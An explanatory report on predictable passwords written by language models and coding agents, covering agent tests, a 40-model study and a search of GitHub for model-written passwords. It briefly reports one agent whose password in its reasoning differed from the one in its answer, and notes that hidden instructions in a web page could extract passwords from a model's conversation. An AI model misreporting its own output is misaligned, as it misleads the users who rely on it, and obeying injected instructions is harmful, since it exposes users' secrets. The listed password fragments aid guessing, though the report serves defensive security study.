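| Gemini-CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | Usually called a secure generator | Usually made one up |

Irregular does not say how many times it ran each test, so "usually" may mean different things for different agents. It also lists the agents Cursor and Antigravity but gives no separate results for them.

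Changing "generate" to "suggest" in the prompt made both Claude Code and Gemini-CLI produce an insecure password instead of a secure one. This is possibly because "suggest" sounds like a request for ideas, which a model would normally answer in conversation.

The agents' reasoning shows that they considered whether to use tools. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reasoned that the request was simple and needed none, but left this out of its reply. GPT-5.2-Codex planned to generate a password "locally, without external tools" and to check with the user first, but only about the length and the types of characters. In another run, the password in its reasoning differed from the one in its answer, so it had apparently made up a second one.

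Many people who use coding agents never ask for a password. They ask for a database or a website, and the agent fills in a password. With some agents, asking for a "secure" MariaDB database often led to a securely generated password. Asking for a MariaDB database, and then asking the agent to configure its main user, could lead to a password the agent made up.

One configuration file from these tests contains the database password `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`. The characters in the middle, `K9mP2v`, also begin one of the Claude passwords in Sky's story, `K9$mP2vL#nX5qR@j`, if the dollar sign is removed. Another file has a 24-character access key, `4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`, that alternates between digits and letters throughout. About one in 18 million keys of that length would do this if their characters were chosen at random from the same 16 hexadecimal characters.

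Web browsers with a built-in agent can have the same problem. When Irregular had OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas register an account on Hacker News, the browser used a password written by the model.

### Is it only a bad habit?

Several readers of Schneier on Security thought the problem would be easy to fix. Patrick Gill pointed out that language models used to be bad at arithmetic too, and expected them to learn to use the operating system's random generator. Matthias Urlichs compared them to people who know they should use a password manager but hit random keys when they are in a hurry. A model can explain how to generate a password properly when asked, so he thought it needed a tool and then training to use it. He suggested that the labs replace the passwords in their training data with instructions to call a tool.

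In the agent tests, Claude Code usually made up its passwords with Opus 4.5 and usually called a generator with Opus 4.6, so a new version can behave much better without being any better at choosing characters. It is unknown whether Anthropic trained this behavior deliberately. The "suggest" test shows that the new behavior is still fragile.

Irregular's claim that the weakness is unfixable applies only to passwords that the model writes itself. It describes the agents' behavior as a gap between what they can do and what they do. It advises AI labs to train their models, and direct their coding agents, to use secure password generation by default.

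More ambitiously, Jang and colleagues propose training models to make random choices properly. Developers could score groups of answers instead of single ones, so that a model would lose points for always giving the same answer, and test models by repeating a request many times. The researchers have not tried this. It might be useful for simulations and surveys, but for passwords it would at best do what a secure generator already does.

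When a model calls a tool to generate a password, the password is only as secure as the tool. Another reader of Schneier's blog, Chris Drake, reported that his model had used `rand()` and `openssl rand` without being told to, and took this as proof that language models create perfect passwords. But `rand()` is an ordinary random function in several programming languages and is usually unsuitable for passwords. Trail of Bits had found the same kind of mistake in 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude wrote password generators with Python's `random` module.

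When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, the models wrote sensible code with Python's ordinary random functions, but separate runs still gave the same few results. This was probably because the system that ran the code always started from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

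That solution is good enough for a dice game but not for a password. If the clock counted in microseconds, an attacker who knew the date and the code would have 86.4 billion possible seeds to search, or about 36 bits. Python's `secrets` module avoids the problem because it takes its randomness from the operating system and ignores such seeds.

Even a random password can leak if the model sees it. A reader named jm noted that an attacker may be able to extract any password in a model's conversation by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. An agent can reduce this risk by sending the generator's output to a file or password manager without displaying it.

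Developers can also put a rule about passwords in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Irregular recommends this only as a supplement to technical controls that block or replace any password an agent makes up.

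## Larger samples and passwords found in public code

Irregular published batches of passwords from only three models, and those batches could not show how often such passwords end up in real software. In spring 2026, the security company GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models made by 11 providers, 8,000 in total. It then looked for similar passwords on GitHub, the most widely used website for storing and sharing code.

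The study probably came out in April. Its GitHub data run to March, and SecuritySenses, a site that collects security news and videos, lists an interview about the study beside an item on attacks that took place from 21 to 23 April. The researcher is Gaetan Ferry, according to the interview, GitGuardian's *The Research Behind Of Detecting And Attributing LLM-Generated Passwords*. His employer sells tools that detect leaked passwords and access keys.

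### Distinct passwords among 200

| Models | Share of distinct passwords | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 70 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | 50–60% | 100–120 |
| GPT-5 family | 100% | 200 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of distinct passwords among the 40 models. Its share was much lower than the 60% in Irregular's test, but the share of distinct passwords falls as a sample grows. If a program picks at random from a list of 100 equally likely passwords, a batch of 50 would contain about 40 distinct ones, or 79%. A batch of 200 would contain about 87, or 43%.

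It is fairer to compare Irregular's 30 distinct passwords with the number expected in a random 50 of GitGuardian's 200. That number depends on how the repeats are spread. The average would be about 18 if one password appeared 131 times and the other 69 once each, and about 39 if every password appeared two or three times. Irregular's 30 is well inside this range, so the two results do not show that the model became more repetitive.

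The chance that two users get the same password would be easier to compare, because it does not depend on sample size. In Irregular's batch, it was about one in eight. GitGuardian did not publish how often each password appeared in its sample, so with 70 distinct passwords out of 200, the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 43%.

A larger sample is more informative about models that do not repeat passwords. A generator that chose evenly among 10,000 passwords would usually produce 50 without a duplicate, but would produce 200 without one only 13% of the time. The GPT-5 models therefore probably have more variety than this generator, although their passwords still follow patterns.

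### The same model under different conditions

The two samples from Claude Opus 4.6 differ by more than chance can explain. Irregular received the password `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` 18 times, but it cannot have appeared in GitGuardian's sample, where every Claude Opus password started with a lowercase letter. Even if its true probability under Irregular's conditions were only 24%, the chance of 200 runs without it would be less than 1 in 10²³.

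A different prompt or different settings may be the cause. Either way, an attacker cannot assume that the most common password in one test is also the most common elsewhere.

The general style seems more stable. GitGuardian used statistics from its Opus 4.6 sample to generate imitation passwords, and the ones it published start with `k7$Lm9#`. Two passwords in Irregular's list start with `k7#Lm9$`, the same string with the two symbols swapped. All of Claude Sonnet 4.6's passwords in GitGuardian's sample started with a capital letter. So did the 50 that a reader of Bruce Schneier's blog got from it under different conditions, apparently in a single conversation.

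### Fragments shared within and between models

Nearly all the models repeated the sequence capital letter, digit, symbol, lowercase letter, with slight variations. Many also reused longer fragments.

| Source | Fragment | Share of passwords containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | `Gx#8dL` | 96% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | `x7#pL9` | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | `vQ7!mZ` | 6% |
| 10 of the 11 providers | `L2` | 27% on average |
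| Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI | `#kL9` | 13% on average |

Llama 3.3 70B included `Gx#8dL` in about 192 of its 200 passwords. A secure random generator using 70 characters would put a particular six-character fragment in a 16-character password about once in 11 billion tries. At least half of the Llama models' passwords were distinct, so if this model was typical, around a hundred different passwords contained `Gx#8dL`.

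GitGuardian also calculates how many times more common each fragment is than in random passwords, but some of these figures are too high. Its figure for `x7#pL9`, 448 billion, matches a calculation that assumes 94 possible characters and only one possible position for the fragment. A 16-character password has 11 possible positions, which reduces the figure to about 41 billion. The figure for `#kL9`, 954 million, matches a calculation for five characters instead of four, so it is too high by a further factor of 94. The percentages in the table do not depend on these calculations.

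The overlap between companies also appears in Irregular's lists. Five of its 50 passwords from GPT-5.2 contain `#pL9`, the last four characters of the Mistral fragment. One Gemini password contains `#kL9`, and 28 of the Claude passwords contain `$kL9`, which differs only in the first character. GitGuardian does not explain why models from different companies share these patterns. The models may have been trained on the same web pages, or some may have been trained on text that other models generated.

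### Searching GitHub for known fragments

Irregular searched GitHub for passwords that models may have written, using two distinctive fragments, `K7#mP9` from the older Claude models' passwords and `k9#vL`, which is common in Gemini 3's. It found "dozens of results", including test code and setup instructions. Searches of the wider web also turned up blog posts and technical documents.

Writing for Sky News, Manthorpe reports 113 results for `K9#mP` (another opening in Claude's passwords) and 14 for `k9#vL`. Most were harmless, because coding agents had written them into security guides, code for testing password strength, or placeholders that a developer was supposed to replace with a real password. Irregular also found some in what it suspected were real servers or services, but neither it nor Manthorpe reports how many, or whether anyone confirmed that the passwords worked.

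These searches show that the passwords appear in public code, but they are a poor measure of how common this is. They miss any password without the chosen fragment, including most of the passwords in Irregular's own lists, and they count example passwords that don't protect anything. A matching fragment also doesn't prove that a model chose the password for that file, because a person could have copied it from a guide.

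### Scoring passwords with Markov chains

GitGuardian used Markov chains to sort millions of passwords without a list of exact fragments. A simple Markov chain for passwords records how often each character follows another.

In Irregular's Claude list, for example, the digit 7 occurs 48 times. The next character is `$` in 31 cases, `#` in 15, and `w` and `v` in one each, so a chain built from this list would give `$` a probability of 65% after a 7. The symbol `$` occurs 50 times, and the next character is `k` in 33 cases, or 66%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 43% chance that a 7 is followed by `$k`. In a random password with 70 possible characters, the chance would be 1 in 4,900.

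Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring characters gives a score for the whole password. A password with many pairs common in Claude's passwords scores well on Claude's chain and badly on the chain of a model whose passwords tend to contain different pairs.

GitGuardian built one chain for each selected model, one for each provider or model family, and a general chain from all the passwords. It then tested them on a second set of passwords written by the models. The chains identified the right model in 55% of cases, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 models, and the right provider in 65%. The errors tended to involve similar models, which share many fragments.

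The company next applied the chains to 34 million passwords that its monitoring system had seen on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. To count a password as written by a model, it appears to have required all of the following:

- a model's chain identified it with more than 75% confidence
- a provider's chain identified it with more than 75% confidence
- the general chain gave it a perplexity below 100

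Perplexity measures how badly a chain predicts a string. On the usual definition, a perplexity of 100 means that predicting each character was as hard, on average, as picking one of 100 equally likely characters. Guessing evenly among the 94 printable keyboard characters other than the space would give every password a perplexity of 94, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. It should still exclude most random strings, because the general chain gives very low probabilities to character pairs that the models rarely wrote.

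### False matches and missed passwords

About 28,000 of the 34 million passwords met the conditions, or 0.08%.

| Provider | Passwords flagged | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
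| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

The 55% accuracy measures how well the chains tell models apart when a model did write the password, not how often they mistake a person's password, or a random one, for a model's. That error rate matters far more here because almost all of the 34 million passwords came from sources other than models. If one in 10,000 of those passed the conditions by accident, about 3,400 of the flagged passwords would be false matches. If one in 1,200 did, false matches could account for all 28,000 flagged passwords.

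GitGuardian compared its chains' scores for the models' passwords with their scores for random strings and ordinary passwords. It published only an average from this comparison, reporting that the general chain was "half as surprised" by the models' passwords. It did not publish the error rate at the thresholds it used.

xAI's models often wrote passwords such as `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023` and `SecureKey789!`, and the chain built from them picked up weak passwords that people had invented, so GitGuardian left xAI out of the GitHub analysis. Some of the remaining matches may be copies of the passwords that Irregular published in February, since the data continue into March.

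The breakdown by provider is less reliable than the total. Qwen has more than twice as many matches as OpenAI, although far more people use ChatGPT. Qwen may be popular for writing code that ends up on GitHub, but the chains may also have attributed passwords from similar models to it. The figure for Anthropic looks more reliable, with an average confidence of 92%.

The 28,000 figure might also be too low. The 75% thresholds probably exclude many passwords that two similar models could both have written, and the chains would not easily recognize a password unlike those in the 8,000-password sample. In one of Irregular's tests, a coding agent setting up a PostgreSQL database used `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`, which is much closer to the xAI passwords than to the usual jumble of characters. A person could easily have written it too, so a classifier based only on the characters could not determine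 its origin with certainty.

### What the flagged passwords were for

Most of the 28,000 passwords were in JSON files, which are commonly used to store data. Many others were in source code or configuration files, including 1,800 `.env` files, where developers keep a program's settings and secret keys. These secrets included encryption keys and passwords for outside services.

GitGuardian quotes a database password from such a file, `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`. It shares the fragment `9mP2v` with `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`, a database password that a coding agent wrote in Irregular's tests. Two random 16-character strings of letters and digits would share a five-character fragment about once in 6.4 million pairs, so a model very probably wrote the password GitGuardian found. The other example is `x7QpL2n9V8F5`, the default password for machines set up with Terraform, a tool that creates servers from text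 files. It contains the common pair `L2`, but it is shorter and has no long fragment to suggest that a model wrote it.

GitGuardian distinguishes two ways such passwords get into code. Some were in the connection details for databases and websites. GitGuardian reasons that a person must have asked a chatbot for these passwords, unless an agent had configured the services. Others were in Terraform files and in commits (saved sets of changes to a project) by coding agents. The agent may have chosen these passwords without anyone asking for one.

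Claude can add a line to a commit crediting itself as co-author. Of the 8,700 commits that contained a password attributed to Anthropic's models, 41 (about 0.5%) had this line. The line is optional, so Claude could have written many more of them. GitGuardian takes the 41 commits as confirmation that agents put their own passwords into code. These commits are better evidence than the passwords alone, but a comparison with other commits containing passwords would help. If 0.5% of those also credited Claude, the credits would not help confirm the classifier's results.

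### How widespread the problem is

GitGuardian concludes that the problem "is not widespread". This deserves some weight because the company would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Its article ends by recommending its own tool, ggshield, which can check coding agents' actions for secrets. The description of the interview with Ferry is more alarming and calls the findings a warning for teams that adopt coding agents. Both can be true, since a rare mistake can still be serious for the company that makes it.

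The 0.08% is a share of all the passwords GitGuardian saw, including any simple ones that people made up. The share among random-looking passwords would be higher, but the article does not give it. The figure also leaves out email and bank passwords that people get from chatbots, because those do not normally appear on GitHub.

Anyone can read a password in public code, so predictability matters more in private code, where the password would otherwise be secret. If agents also choose predictable passwords there, an attacker might guess one without seeing the code. Public data can suggest how often agents do this, but private projects may use different agents and review code more strictly.

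Flagged passwords averaged about 1,500 a week during the study. Whether that rate has since changed is unknown. Public code is growing quickly, with 43% more commits in 2025 than in 2024 (GitGuardian, 2026), which could raise the rate. But GitHub now uses an AI detector to look for passwords before developers upload their code (Pogorelec, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, October 2026). This could reduce the number of passwords in public code even if models write them the same way as before, so a new count would be hard to compare with the old one.

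### Models released since the tests

Nobody appears to have published a similar password test of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *GhostAction Crosses Paths With PolinRider* (2026), a later article from GitGuardian, the company behind the 40-model study, is about attacks on software projects. The February figures come from tests of older models, so applying them to the current ones would be a guess.

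Newer models have had mixed results in tests of other random choices. Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated its lottery numbers, while GPT-5.4 varied its random numbers more than GPT-4o had. Neither result shows how often a current model repeats a password, or whether it would call a secure random generator instead.
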